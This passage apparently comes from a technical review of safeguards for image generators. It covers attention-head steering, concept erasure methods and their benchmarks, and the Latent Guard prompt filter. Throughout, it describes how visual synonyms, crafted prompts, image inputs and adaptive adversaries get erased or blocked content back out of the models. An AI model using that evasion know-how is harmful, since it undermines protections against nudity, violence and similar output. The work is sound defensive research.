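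That concentration is partly due to the method. The lasso is designed to produce few non-zero weights, and heads outside the chosen layers were excluded from the start. Each layer or head supplies 50 scores per prompt, one for every step, so the regression had far more scores than training prompts. When many scores rise and fall together, as scores from neighbouring steps are likely to, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest. The chosen heads are therefore enough to tell the two groups of prompts apart, but other heads might have worked as well.

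A further check supports the choice. Huang and colleagues took the five highest-ranked heads and, for each, the 20 generation runs in which its contribution came closest to the reference. They did the same for five random heads. Among the 100 peak activations in each group, they counted the runs that produced unsafe images:

| Prompts mixed with harmless ones | Chosen heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
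| Visual synonyms, violence | 96 | 19 |
| Visual synonyms, nudity | 100 | 9 |
| Explicit prompts, violence | 100 | 56 |
| Explicit prompts, nudity | 100 | 63 |

The results for visual synonyms are expected, since the regression selected these heads for separating such prompts from harmless ones. The explicit prompts are the better test because they were not used to select the heads. Explicit prompts also made random heads respond in more than half of the peak activations, which fits the finding that explicit wording affects much of the network.

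Research on harmless concepts also supports this. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their relevance to 34 visual concepts, such as material and animals. They generated 2,100 images and recorded which concept each head responded to most at every step. They then weakened the heads one by one, multiplying their attention weights for the prompt's words by −2. When they started with the heads most relevant to material, a copper object in the picture stopped looking like copper after they had weakened 11. When they started with the least relevant heads, this took 71. Eleven heads are about 9% of the 128, close to the share that Huang and colleagues found with a different method.

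### A push away from the reference

The safeguard acts only on the chosen heads, about 9% of all heads for nudity and 11% for violence. At every step, it compares a head's contribution v with the contribution a that the same head makes for the reference prompt, and replaces v with

v′ = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · â

where â is a rescaled to length 1 and α sets the strength of the push. The gate ω depends on how similar the two contributions are:

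ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a) / β))

If v points away from the reference, the gate is 0 and v stays the same. As the similarity rises from 0 to the threshold β, the gate opens in proportion, and above β it stays fully open. With α and β both set to 1, the formula becomes ordinary projection, which removes exactly the part of v that lies along the reference. Huang and colleagues found ordinary projection too weak to stop visual synonyms.

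Their own settings are far stronger, with α at 6 for nudity and 4.5 for violence, and β at 0.01 for both. A cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, so a tilt of less than one degree from perpendicular towards the reference is enough to trigger the full push. Suppose v has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the reference. Projection would reduce its component along the reference from 0.3 to 0, while the safeguard at strength 6 would reduce it to −5.7. The new contribution would be almost six times as long and point nearly opposite to the reference.

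In practice, the gate works almost like an on/off switch. *SP-Guard* (2025) also adapts its correction to how unsafe a prompt appears to be, and adds a mask that confines the correction to the unsafe part of the picture. Huang and colleagues' safeguard has no such mask, so if it leaves harmless pictures largely intact, that is probably because most of the heads it uses should respond weakly to harmless prompts.

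A control experiment supports this explanation. When Huang and colleagues pushed random heads instead of the selected ones, attack success on visual synonyms fell to 0.00 for both concepts, but the pictures were ruined. FID rose from about 69 without protection to 260 in the nudity test and 549 in the violence test, whereas it stayed between 66 and 69 with the selected heads. A low attack success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works, because a detector also finds nothing unsafe in a ruined picture.

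### What the intervention shows about cause

The regression can show only that certain heads are active when unsafe content appears. Changing their activity and finding that the content disappears is stronger evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what each kind of evidence supports. Correlations show that a behaviour can be read from a component. Interventions show that changing the component changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that it is the only component responsible or that the result will carry over to new kinds of input.

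The comparison shows that a push at the chosen heads removes the refused content and spares most of the picture, while the same push at random heads destroys all of it. Huang and colleagues also describe the chosen heads as injecting the unsafe meaning and as a bottleneck for it, but the evidence for that is thinner. A push several times larger than the original contribution takes the network far outside its normal range, so it could suppress the content by disrupting later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against this kind of inference because steering a model can work through unintended pathways.

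*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing, but after permanent damage to the region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden intervention also disturbs circuits it doesn't target. Neural networks have a related problem, because later components can partly compensate for attention heads that researchers remove.

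The opposite experiment would copy the chosen heads' contributions from a run on an explicit prompt into a run on a harmless one. If the refused concept then appeared, this would show that the heads can supply the concept as well as disrupt it. The distinction matters for building safeguards. If the heads are a bottleneck, any new wording will have to act through them, but if the push works by general disruption, a new wording might bypass them. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a comparable gap in language models that make sign errors in mathematics. The same procedure located the error in five models, but intervening there worked in only four.

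### Comparison with other safeguards

Huang and colleagues compared their method with 16 published safeguards, one of which they left out of the results because it damaged ordinary pictures too badly. Besides SAFREE, SafeGuider and SLD, the strongest or best-known were these:

- AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder against crafted prompts.
- ESD retrains the noise-removing network.
- UCE edits the matrices W_K and W_V directly.
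- Receler adds a small trained module that erases the concept.
- ConceptPrune removes neurons.
- CAD suppresses attention heads that it links to the concept.

The table gives attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the FID of the version fitted for nudity.

| Safeguard | Nudity, visual synonyms | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, visual synonyms | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 68.58 |
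| SAFREE | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 68.09 |
| SafeGuider | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 68.38 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 77.37 |
| ESD | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 69.41 |
| UCE | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 110.35 |
| Receler | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 70.10 |
| SLD, strong setting | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 72.77 |
| ConceptPrune | 0.11 | 0.19 | not reported | 72.25 |
| CAD | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 68.31 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 68.99 |

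The new safeguard did best on visual synonyms for both concepts and changed ordinary pictures only slightly. It also lowered the rate on explicit nudity prompts from 0.45 to 0.02. Generation took 3.99 seconds per image, compared with 3.11 without protection and 4.43 with SAFREE.

Its lead over the best rivals is based on few images. The nudity test has 89 visual synonyms, so a rate of 0.03 means three unsafe images and ConceptPrune's 0.11 means ten. The violence test has 121, and zero unsafe images out of 121 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

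The nudity detector makes the new safeguard's lead look larger than it is, because it counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as hits. These account for 130 of the 252 body parts it marked in the unprotected model's pictures. Without them, the count for visual synonyms is 122 with no protection, 4 with the new safeguard, 4 with ConceptPrune, 5 with Receler, 6 with AdvUnlearn and 8 with CAD. Several older methods therefore stop visual synonyms for nudity about as well as the new one, which stands out mainly because it also keeps image quality good.

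The violence results complicate the claim that visual synonyms escape text-based safeguards. SAFREE and SafeGuider, which both edit the embedding, cut the rate from 0.65 to 0.08 and 0.11, respectively. Many of the test prompts must still have contained textual clues to their subject. Projection in the text space has limits, but it clearly works on some prompts that Huang and colleagues class as visual synonyms.

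CAD locates heads using explicit prompts alone, yet it still brought visual synonyms down to 0.12 for both concepts. This agrees with the finding that both kinds of prompt pass through some of the same heads, and it suggests that a developer can find many of those heads without using visual synonyms.

Huang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by retraining three older methods on the same visual synonyms as the new safeguard. On nudity, both ESD and AdvUnlearn reached an attack success rate of 0.00, below the new safeguard's 0.03. ESD's FID rose only from 69.41 to 70.45, and AdvUnlearn's improved from 77.37 to 70.24. ConceptPrune gained less, and its FID worsened to 82.87. Huang and colleagues conclude that their safeguard's advantage comes from precise targeting and not merely from training on visual synonyms. For blocking nudity, however, the training examples seem to explain most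 of the advantage. The retrained methods' results for violence can't help settle this, because they match nudity results for one method or another to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

### Harmless near misses, newer generators and an informed adversary

A safeguard that targets how pictures look should have the most trouble with harmless pictures that look similar to blocked ones. Huang and colleagues had a language model write harmless prompts that share colours or shapes with each refused concept. Pictures matched their prompts best under their safeguard, with cosine similarities (multiplied by 100) of 35.32 for the nudity set and 34.77 for the violence set, compared with 33.12 and 33.26 for the unprotected model. A safeguard that left these pictures alone should score the same as the unprotected model, so the higher scores are odd. However, each set has only five prompts,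 so chance could easily produce differences of this size.

Li and colleagues adapted their detector with 200 harmless prompts close to unsafe concepts, then tested it on 1,600 similar ones. It wrongly blocked 5.27% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.25% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Nobody has yet tested the head-based safeguard on a comparable scale, so how well it distinguishes unsafe prompts from harmless ones close to them remains largely unknown.

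The heads found in one generator do not carry over to another, so Huang and colleagues repeated the search for each model. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the safeguard cut the attack success rate on visual synonyms from 54% to 2% for nudity and from 51% to 4% for violence. The search also worked on FLUX.1, which has a newer and different architecture, a transformer in which text and image share the attention layers. But the protection there was much weaker than the near-complete protection on the older models. The rate fell from 85.4% to 39.7% for nudity and from 57.9% to 26.3% for violence. The best of the four other methods tested on FLUX.1 reduced the rates only to 67.2% and 43.0%.

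Huang and colleagues also tested an adversary who knew how the safeguard worked. The adapted prompts lowered the activity that the safeguard responds to, but they drifted far from their original meaning, and the attack success rate stayed near zero in every setting. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of adversary, designed by the team that built the safeguard.

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and the standard test prompts date from the same generation of models. In Huang and colleagues' tests, prompts from MMA-Diffusion produced nudity on the unprotected model 73% of the time. *InGuard* tested prompts from the same collection on five current generators, and a judge model flagged 1.2% to 25.5% of the pictures as pornographic. The detectors differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but these prompts, tuned on old models,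 evidently work much less well on new ones. Ring-A-Bell prompts held up better, with 45% to 60% of pictures flagged. Visual synonyms use ordinary language, so they might carry over more easily than prompts tuned to one model, and the unprotected rates on FLUX.1 are consistent with that.

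## Experiments on models from which a concept has been erased

Unlike the safeguards in the last two sections, concept erasure changes the model's weights. The developer usually names the concept with one word or a short phrase, and the change also affects related wordings. It may miss some descriptions of the concept, and it may also affect similar but harmless concepts.

### Retraining the network and editing its matrices

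ESD, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, retrains the noise-removing network. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original network, ε₀, and trains a second copy, ε_θ, to minimise

‖ε_θ(z, c) − [ε₀(z) − η(ε₀(z, c) − ε₀(z))]‖²

Here z is the noisy latent, c is the text for the concept, such as "car", and ε₀(z) is the prediction without any text. The difference ε₀(z, c) − ε₀(z) is the change that the word "car" makes to the prediction. The minus sign in front of η reverses that change, and η sets the strength of the reversal. Guidance multiplies the change, which normally pushes the picture towards a car but in the retrained network pushes it away from one.

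Suppose that for one entry of the latent, the original network predicts 0.2 without text and 0.5 with "car". With η = 1, the training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original network's combined prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The retrained network's combined prediction is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, if its prediction without text is still 0.2.

The formula does not include "hatchback" or "bus", so the effect on those words depends on how much the network's response to them relies on the weights that training changed for "car". Many methods therefore add a second term. *AEGIS* (the erasure method, not Huang and colleagues' safeguard) gives its general form as λ‖ε_θ(z, r) − ε₀(z, r)‖², averaged over texts r for concepts that the developer wants to keep. This term penalises any change in how the network responds to those concepts.

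UCE, published in 2024, needs no training run. It recalculates the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. For each original matrix W₀, it looks for a new matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the texts to erase and the second over the texts to keep. The vector vᵢ is the output that an erased text should now have, for instance the original matrix's output for "road" or for an empty prompt. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step, which is why researchers call the method closed-form:

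W = (Σᵢ vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The simplest case shows how such an edit spreads. Suppose that the developer erases one text c, lists nothing to keep, and adds only a small penalty λ‖W − W₀‖² on changes to the matrix. The output for any other embedding e then becomes

W e = W₀ e + [(c · e) / (‖c‖² + λ)] (v − W₀ c)

If embeddings have length 1 and λ is small, the factor in square brackets is almost exactly the cosine similarity between e and c. A word with a similarity of 0.6 to "car" gets about 60% of the redirection, whether the word is "hatchback" or "garage". Projection in the text space had the same weakness. A list of texts to keep can protect "garage", but only if the developer thinks to include it.

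### Seventy-nine objects and their variants

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark called SEE that measures how far erasure spreads. It uses 79 everyday objects from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, sorted into 11 broader classes. Each prompt names an object and can give it one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, or omit any of these, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. Each model generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 in total.

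The prompts form a tree. "Vehicle" is at the top of one branch, with "car" and "bus" below it, and "red car" and "small red wooden car" below "car". Erasing a concept should remove everything beneath it and leave the rest of the tree unchanged. A model with "car" erased should therefore fail to draw a red car but still draw a bus.

Saha and colleagues tested ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn and three other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these three, RECE and MACE also use closed-form edits, and SPM attaches a small adapter to the network. The researchers used a CLIP classifier and three vision-language models to check the pictures for the erased concept. The table gives the share of pictures in which the CLIP classifier detected it. The vision-language models' results were within three percentage points of the classifier's.

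| Method | Concept to erase | Concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |

Even the best method left the erased concept in almost a quarter of the pictures. Most of these failures came from prompts that were less similar to the erased name, measured by either cosine similarity or the number of attributes added. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but still let it draw a red bird.

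Erasing a concept also damaged concepts that were meant to be kept, especially those closest to the erased name. With four of the methods, erasing "cup" reduced cups to between 8% and 10% of the pictures that should have shown them, and cut wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 48%. Erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods left the model unable to produce a blue chair. Editing the weights therefore involves the same trade-off between coverage and selectivity as editing the text.

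The averages hide large differences between objects. Cars were among the three hardest to erase. Prompts for cars and their variants still produced cars in 34.5% of pictures after UCE had erased "car", 61.4% after MACE, 68.1% after RECE and 81.3% after SPM. Forks, beds and toasters seemed the easiest, but that is partly because even the unedited model drew them in fewer than 40% of pictures.

The amount of damage erasure does to kept concepts is less certain than the table suggests. A fall from 92% to about 55% across all other objects means that many unrelated ones must have been affected too, but tests with ordinary captions show a much smaller drop. In the tests for *AEGIS*, erasing churches with ESD lowered the score for how well pictures match their captions only from 0.311 to 0.300. Captions describe whole scenes, so one missing object lowers the score only a little, but failures in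 nearly half of all prompts should lower it more. The finding that damage is greatest for concepts close to the erased one is more reliable than the estimate of its overall size.

### From "vehicle" to "red car"

Developers usually want to block broad categories, so the classes at the top of the tree matter most to them. Saha and colleagues erased each of the 11 class names and then prompted the model with the names of objects beneath it. After erasing "vehicle", they asked for "a car" and "a red car" and checked whether the picture showed a vehicle.

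Removing the word "vehicle" had almost no effect on cars, buses and bicycles. The unedited model produced a vehicle in 95.7% of these pictures, and the six edited models did so in 91.6% to 95.4%. Furniture, animals and food gave similar results. With every method, for example, the model suppressed the prompt "food" but still drew a large pizza. Saha and colleagues count six classes with escape rates above 80% in one place and eight in another, but according to their figures, seven classes exceed 80% for all six methods.

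Erasing "kitchen" or "indoor" had effects further down the tree than erasing "vehicle" did. Erasing "kitchen" lowered the rate for objects such as cups and forks from 94.5% to between 59% and 66%, and erasing "indoor" lowered the rate for its objects from 86% to between 57% and 62%. Saha and colleagues don't explain the difference.

A developer who erased "vehicle" and tested only that word would conclude that the erasure had worked. The natural remedy is to erase the subclasses too. Saha and colleagues tried this one level down, with an object and its 63 variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". When they erased all the variants together, models still drew couches. Erasing them one after another worked much better, although RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects.

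Successive edits may work better because each starts from the already edited model and acts on whatever remains of the concept, while a joint edit has to meet every requirement at once. But the comparison measured only how often the erased object appeared. If one edit for "cup" can halve the number of wine glasses, 63 edits in a row could do considerably more harm to other objects.

Saha and colleagues also ran four of the methods, leaving out ESD and AdvUnlearn, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. The average rates were almost the same.

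### Attributes that outlive their object

Erasure can also attach an attribute to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues erased an object from models, then prompted them with that object, described by an attribute, followed by a second object, as in "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". A model with benches erased should draw an ordinary bird, but some drew a wooden one.

The unedited model wrongly applied the attribute to the second object in 35% of the pictures. After erasure, the rate rose to 52% with UCE and to between 57% and 61% with the other five methods, according to the CLIP classifier. This error was more common with size words than with colours or materials.

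Maps of the cross-attention weights suggest how this happens. The token "wooden" still supplies its own key and value, since the edit removed only "bench". In the unedited model, most of the attention to "wooden" comes from the image positions where the bench forms. With no bench in the picture, that attention comes from the bird's positions instead. When erasure fails and the erased object appears anyway, the attention to its name is scattered across the background instead of concentrated on the object.

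The stray attributes matter for safety because they show that removing a noun does not remove all of the prompt's description of it. A detector that looks only for the erased object will report success on a picture that still has other features of the refused content.

### Reworded and crafted prompts

SEE varies its prompts in a regular way. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared plain prompts with crafted ones, again on harmless objects. They erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures that includes aeroplanes, cars and trucks. For each class, they generated 150 pictures from five simple phrasings and used an object detector to count how many still showed the object. They then repeated the test with prompts altered by Ring-A-Bell.

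| Method | Plain prompts | Crafted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The three methods look fairly similar on plain prompts. Crafted prompts more than doubled ESD's failure rate and doubled UCE's, but didn't change Receler's. The likely reason is that only Receler trains against crafted prompts.

Besides text, many editing tools accept an existing picture or an embedding that a user has trained on a few pictures. Weng and colleagues found that these inputs brought back erased objects far more often than text did. In the most exposed setting, the rate passed 90% for erasure methods that had not been trained against crafted prompts. The researchers conclude that erasure mostly breaks the link between the words and the picture, and that the model can still draw the object.

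They also built a remedy, IRECE, that works without retraining. At one chosen step of drawing, it uses the cross-attention of an unedited model to find where the erased object is forming. It marks those positions in a mask M, with 1 for the object and 0 elsewhere, and replaces the marked part of the latent x with fresh noise ξ:

x* = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ ξ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position, so the surroundings keep their values. The edited model then finishes the picture. IRECE lowered the reproduction rate by up to 40% in the hardest case, where drawing starts from an existing picture. IRECE requires running an unedited model alongside the edited one, so it suits a hosted service better than a model that people download.

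*AEGIS* suggests why erasing a concept under a single name leaves gaps. Its experiments compared the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts for one sensitive word and for four words with related meanings. The prediction for one of the four was nearly the same as for the sensitive word, while the predictions for the other three were quite different. Training ESD on the sensitive word greatly changed the predictions for that word and the one most like it, but barely changed those for the other three.

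A formula in the same work makes the limit precise. Let Δ be the squared distance between the original predictions for the erased word and for the replacement. If training brings the prediction for the erased word to within a squared distance δ of the original prediction for the replacement, it must have moved by a squared distance of at least (√Δ − √δ)². With Δ = 9 and δ = 1, this minimum is 4. The guarantee applies only to the word used in training.

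Ordinary paraphrases are a milder test than crafted prompts, and closer to what most users write. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, treat stability under paraphrase as a formal requirement. Their method leaves the weights alone and corrects the prompt's embedding e, but its purpose is the same and they compare it with methods that edit weights. If T is the correction, there must be a constant L such that, for any small change d in the embedding,

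‖T(e + d) − T(e)‖ ≤ L‖d‖

A paraphrase that moves the embedding slightly may then move the corrected embedding only slightly. The correction itself subtracts the concept's direction in proportion to how strongly the prompt contains it:

T(e) = e − ρ(e_c − e_∅)

where e_c is the embedding of the concept, e_∅ that of an empty prompt, and ρ a score between 0 and 1. A smooth S-shaped curve turns the cosine similarity α between the prompt and the concept's direction into that score: ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β)/γ)). Take a threshold β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.05, both invented for illustration. A prompt with α = 0.6 gets a score of 0.88, one at the threshold gets 0.5, and one with α = 0.4 gets 0.12.

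A smaller γ separates prompts more cleanly, but it also makes the curve steeper and increases the constant L, so two paraphrases on either side of the threshold can receive very different corrections. The requirement covers only rewordings that the text encoder places close together, which leaves out visual synonyms.

The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so traces of "car" end up in the embeddings of the words around it. Xiong and colleagues therefore correct the whole sequence, whereas SAFREE corrects selected tokens. When a prompt contains several unwanted concepts, they encode the names together as one phrase, because subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would remove their shared bird features twice. An optional detector checks the finished image and, if the concept is still there, triggers a second attempt with a stronger correction.

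### Training against the worst nearby input

Receler's result suggests training on the inputs that defeat an erasure, and a family of methods does so. They treat erasure as a min–max problem:

min over θ of [ max over c′ near c of R(θ, c′) + λ K(θ) ]

R measures how well the input c′ restores the erased concept c in a model with weights θ. K measures how far the model has changed on everything else. Training alternates between an inner step, which finds the nearby input that best restores the concept, and an outer step, which adjusts the weights so that this input no longer restores the concept while other concepts stay as they were.

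An invented example shows what the inner maximum adds. Suppose an edited model still draws a car for 2% of prompts with the erased word, 10% with a second wording and 70% with a third. Training on the erased word alone would have almost nothing left to correct. Training on all three equally would reduce their average rate, which starts at about 27%. The min–max method trains on the third wording because its rate is the highest.

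Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, use a language model to write varied descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church", and train on random weighted averages of their embeddings. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so every average lies between the descriptions. Training therefore covers the space between known wordings thoroughly, but it doesn't directly cover unexpected wordings outside that space.

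Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, follow the min–max scheme. Their method, S-GRACE, retrains the text encoder and takes about four minutes per concept. Write E₀ for the original encoder and E for the one in training. For each input c′ from the inner step and each harmless "anchor" text a, the outer step minimises the average of

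[1 + cos(E₀(c), E(c′))] + α[1 − cos(E₀(c′), E(c′))] + β‖E₀(a) − E(a)‖²

The first part pushes the input away from the erased concept. The second keeps the input near its original position, so that it ends up with a related but harmless meaning. The third holds the anchors in place. A language model supplies the anchors by listing things that often appear with the concept but aren't part of it.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on objects, using 50 prompts for each. The rates below are averages over plain prompts and three kinds of crafted prompts, with one image per prompt. FID is calculated on images generated from ordinary captions.

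| Method | Garbage truck | FID | Parachute | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 14.05 | 95.5% | 14.05 |
| ESD | 13.5% | 18.17 | 30.5% | 17.79 |
| RECE | 4.5% | 14.93 | 18.0% | 14.76 |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.0% | 14.62 | 12.5% | 14.85 |
| RACE | 1.5% | 26.13 | 17.5% | 19.93 |
| Receler | 0.5% | 16.37 | 18.0% | 14.85 |
| S-GRACE | 0.0% | 15.84 | 1.0% | 15.79 |

All the methods below ESD in the table use some form of training against inputs that restore the erased concept, and all of them beat ESD. S-GRACE beats Receler by only one picture out of 200 for garbage trucks, but by a large margin for parachutes. These tests don't show whether a model from which garbage trucks have been erased can still draw an ordinary truck.

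Objects are also easier to erase than unsafe concepts. The same average was 8.8% for nudity, 22.5% for violence and 50.7% for illegal activity. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the more complex meaning of such concepts, which fits the finding that unsafe words point in many different directions in the text space. They also report that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to at least one published embedding-based attack.

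*AEGIS* applies the same scheme to the noise-removing network. To keep other concepts, it sets K(θ) to half the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones, instead of using a list of texts to keep. The reasoning is that a short list can't represent everything a generator has learned, and might even teach the erased concept back.

Erasing and keeping often pull the weights in opposite directions. Let g be the gradient for erasure and k the gradient for keeping. When the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, *AEGIS* replaces g with

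g − ω [(g · k) / ‖k‖²] k

At ω = 1, the correction removes exactly the part of the erasure step that works against preserving the model's other abilities. Training starts with ω at 0 so that erasure comes first, then raises it. With nudity as the erased concept, crafted prompts succeeded 8.45% of the time with the correction and 26.24% without it. The correction also improved FID from 19.84 to 17.43.

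These results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and different training data, the rate under the same kind of crafted prompts rose from 8.45% to 26.76% for nudity and from 6% to 16% for churches. Protection measured on one model may therefore not hold on another.

The published measurements also disagree with each other for some methods. Both Yin and colleagues and *AEGIS* erased "church" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it with prompts from the same crafting method. For RECE, both report a success rate of 54%. For Receler, Yin and colleagues report 6% and *AEGIS* 50%. AdvUnlearn shows a similar gap, 6% against 58%, but *AEGIS* gives a reason for it. Its tests applied every method to the noise-removing network, whereas AdvUnlearn normally retrains the text encoder. The gap for Receler has no such explanation, so its stable rate in Weng and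 colleagues' tests needs independent confirmation.

### How wide a neighbourhood to cover

The developer must choose what counts as "near c" in the min–max formula. Yin and colleagues varied this choice in several ways, with nudity as the erased concept and 142 test prompts crafted to restore it. The score for how well a picture matches its text is a cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

| Version of S-GRACE | Concept restored | Text match | FID |
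|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs free to drift from the concept's meaning | 73.94% | 31.23 | 13.36 |
| Inputs held very close to it | 37.32% | 30.97 | 11.98 |
| Inputs held moderately close (the chosen version) | 12.68% | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| Twice as many inputs | 11.97% | 29.21 | 15.96 |
| No pull towards a related meaning | 0.00% | 16.04 | 91.12 |
| No harmless anchors | 0.00% | 16.70 | 87.27 |

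Inputs that drifted freely were poor examples of the concept, so training against them gave little protection. Holding them too close to the concept was also a mistake because, according to Yin and colleagues, it lowers the quality of the inputs. Their formula suggests another reason. With their setting of α = 1.2, the first two parts of the formula alone move an input with a similarity of 0.8 to the concept until the two are almost at right angles. An input identical to the concept stays where it is, because the pull towards its old position is stronger than the push away. The method needs inputs that are close to the concept but not identical to it.

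Doubling the number of inputs covers more of the neighbourhood. Yin and colleagues report that this improves robustness but does more damage to other concepts. The improvement is only one prompt out of 142 (18 versus 17, or 12.68% versus 11.97%). FID rose by almost one point, so on this evidence the wider coverage mainly made the model worse.

The last two rows have perfect scores only because removing the parts of the formula that limit the change leaves the model unable to draw coherent pictures of anything. Yin and colleagues call such a model trivially robust.

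Some published methods are less extreme cases. *AEGIS* tested one called SH on churches and found that one kind of crafted prompt succeeded only 6% of the time, the same rate as for *AEGIS* itself. But SH's FID was 68.02, compared with 19.06 for *AEGIS* and 16.70 for the unedited model.

### The cost to harmless neighbours

FID on everyday captions detects a collapse like that one, but, as in the tests of CALM, most captions are too unrelated to the unwanted concept to reveal damage to similar concepts. Li, Xiong and colleagues therefore propose a measure that prompts the edited model for harmless things that resemble the unwanted concept in shape or setting. This test is most important for methods that learn from reference pictures, because they may learn to suppress a shape or a pose along with the object.

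Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, measured the damage directly. For each of the seven usual categories of unsafe content, a language model wrote ten harmless phrases that lie close to it. Many are figures of speech, such as "burning desire" and "shooting for the stars". Several erasure methods work by moving unsafe concepts towards the model's response to an empty prompt, and Vice and colleagues checked whether the harmless phrases moved the same way. Their measure for edited text encoders is

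Δ = cos(x, u) − cos(x̂, û)

where x is the embedding of the phrase, u that of the empty prompt, and the hats mark the same embeddings after the edit. A negative value means that the phrase has moved towards the empty prompt. When a method edits the noise-removing network, they compare generated pictures in the same way.

Harmless phrases moved up to 32% closer to the empty prompt. Such a phrase has less influence on the picture, and the generator puts other content in its place. Vice and colleagues show this with SafeCLIP, a text encoder retrained to suppress unsafe content. Given a prompt for a chef slicing meat, a generator with this encoder left out both the knife and the meat. Another prompt, which involved the colour red, produced a dog instead of a boy, presumably because red lies close to blood.

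The 32% shift is the largest reported, and it comes from an unusual sample, figures of speech. These share words with unsafe content more often than they resemble it visually, and people rarely request pictures of phrases like "a burning desire". The wine glass results in SEE better reflect everyday use, and they show an effect in the same direction.

Vice and colleagues conclude that developers should leave the model unedited. Their alternative generates two images in parallel from the same noise, one from the original prompt and one from a safe description, and blends their latents during the early steps. This preserves related harmless concepts as long as a detector recognises which prompts need it. Their best detectors identified the category of unsafe content correctly up to 78% of the time. But the image-generation experiments used the correct labels from the test sets instead of the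 detector's predictions, so the results leave out the errors a working system would make.

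## Tests of filters, and how evasion and fidelity are measured

A developer who does not want to change the model can screen prompts before they reach it. A list of forbidden words is easy to update but misses most rewordings. A trained classifier can recognise rewordings, but the developer has to retrain it to block a new concept. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in a filter that compares the meaning of a prompt with an editable list of concepts.

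### How Latent Guard compares prompts with concepts

Latent Guard adds a small network to the generator's own text encoder. To check a prompt against the concept "car", this network uses cross-attention, with the concept supplying the queries and the prompt's tokens supplying the keys and values. In "a man washes his hatchback", most of the weight should then fall on "hatchback". The result is an embedding h(p, c) of the prompt p that emphasises whatever relates to the concept c. The filter compares it with the concept's own embedding h(c) and blocks the prompt if

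1 − cos(h(c), h(p, c)) < γ for at least one concept c on the list.

To train the network, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about each unsafe concept, then rewrite each prompt without the concept. For cars, a pair might be "a man washes his car" and "a man washes his dog". Training pulls the concept's embedding towards the first prompt and pushes it away from the second and from prompts about other concepts.

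The resulting dataset, CoPro, has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. Liu and colleagues trained on 578 of the concepts and tested on three kinds of prompt. Explicit prompts name the concept, synonym prompts use another word for it, and adversarial prompts replace it with text crafted to produce nearly the same embedding. Half the prompts in each test set are harmless, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

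| Filter | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Plain CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

The language model did better on adversarial prompts, but it has 7 billion parameters and took 0.38 seconds per prompt. Latent Guard adds 1.3 million parameters and about a millisecond.

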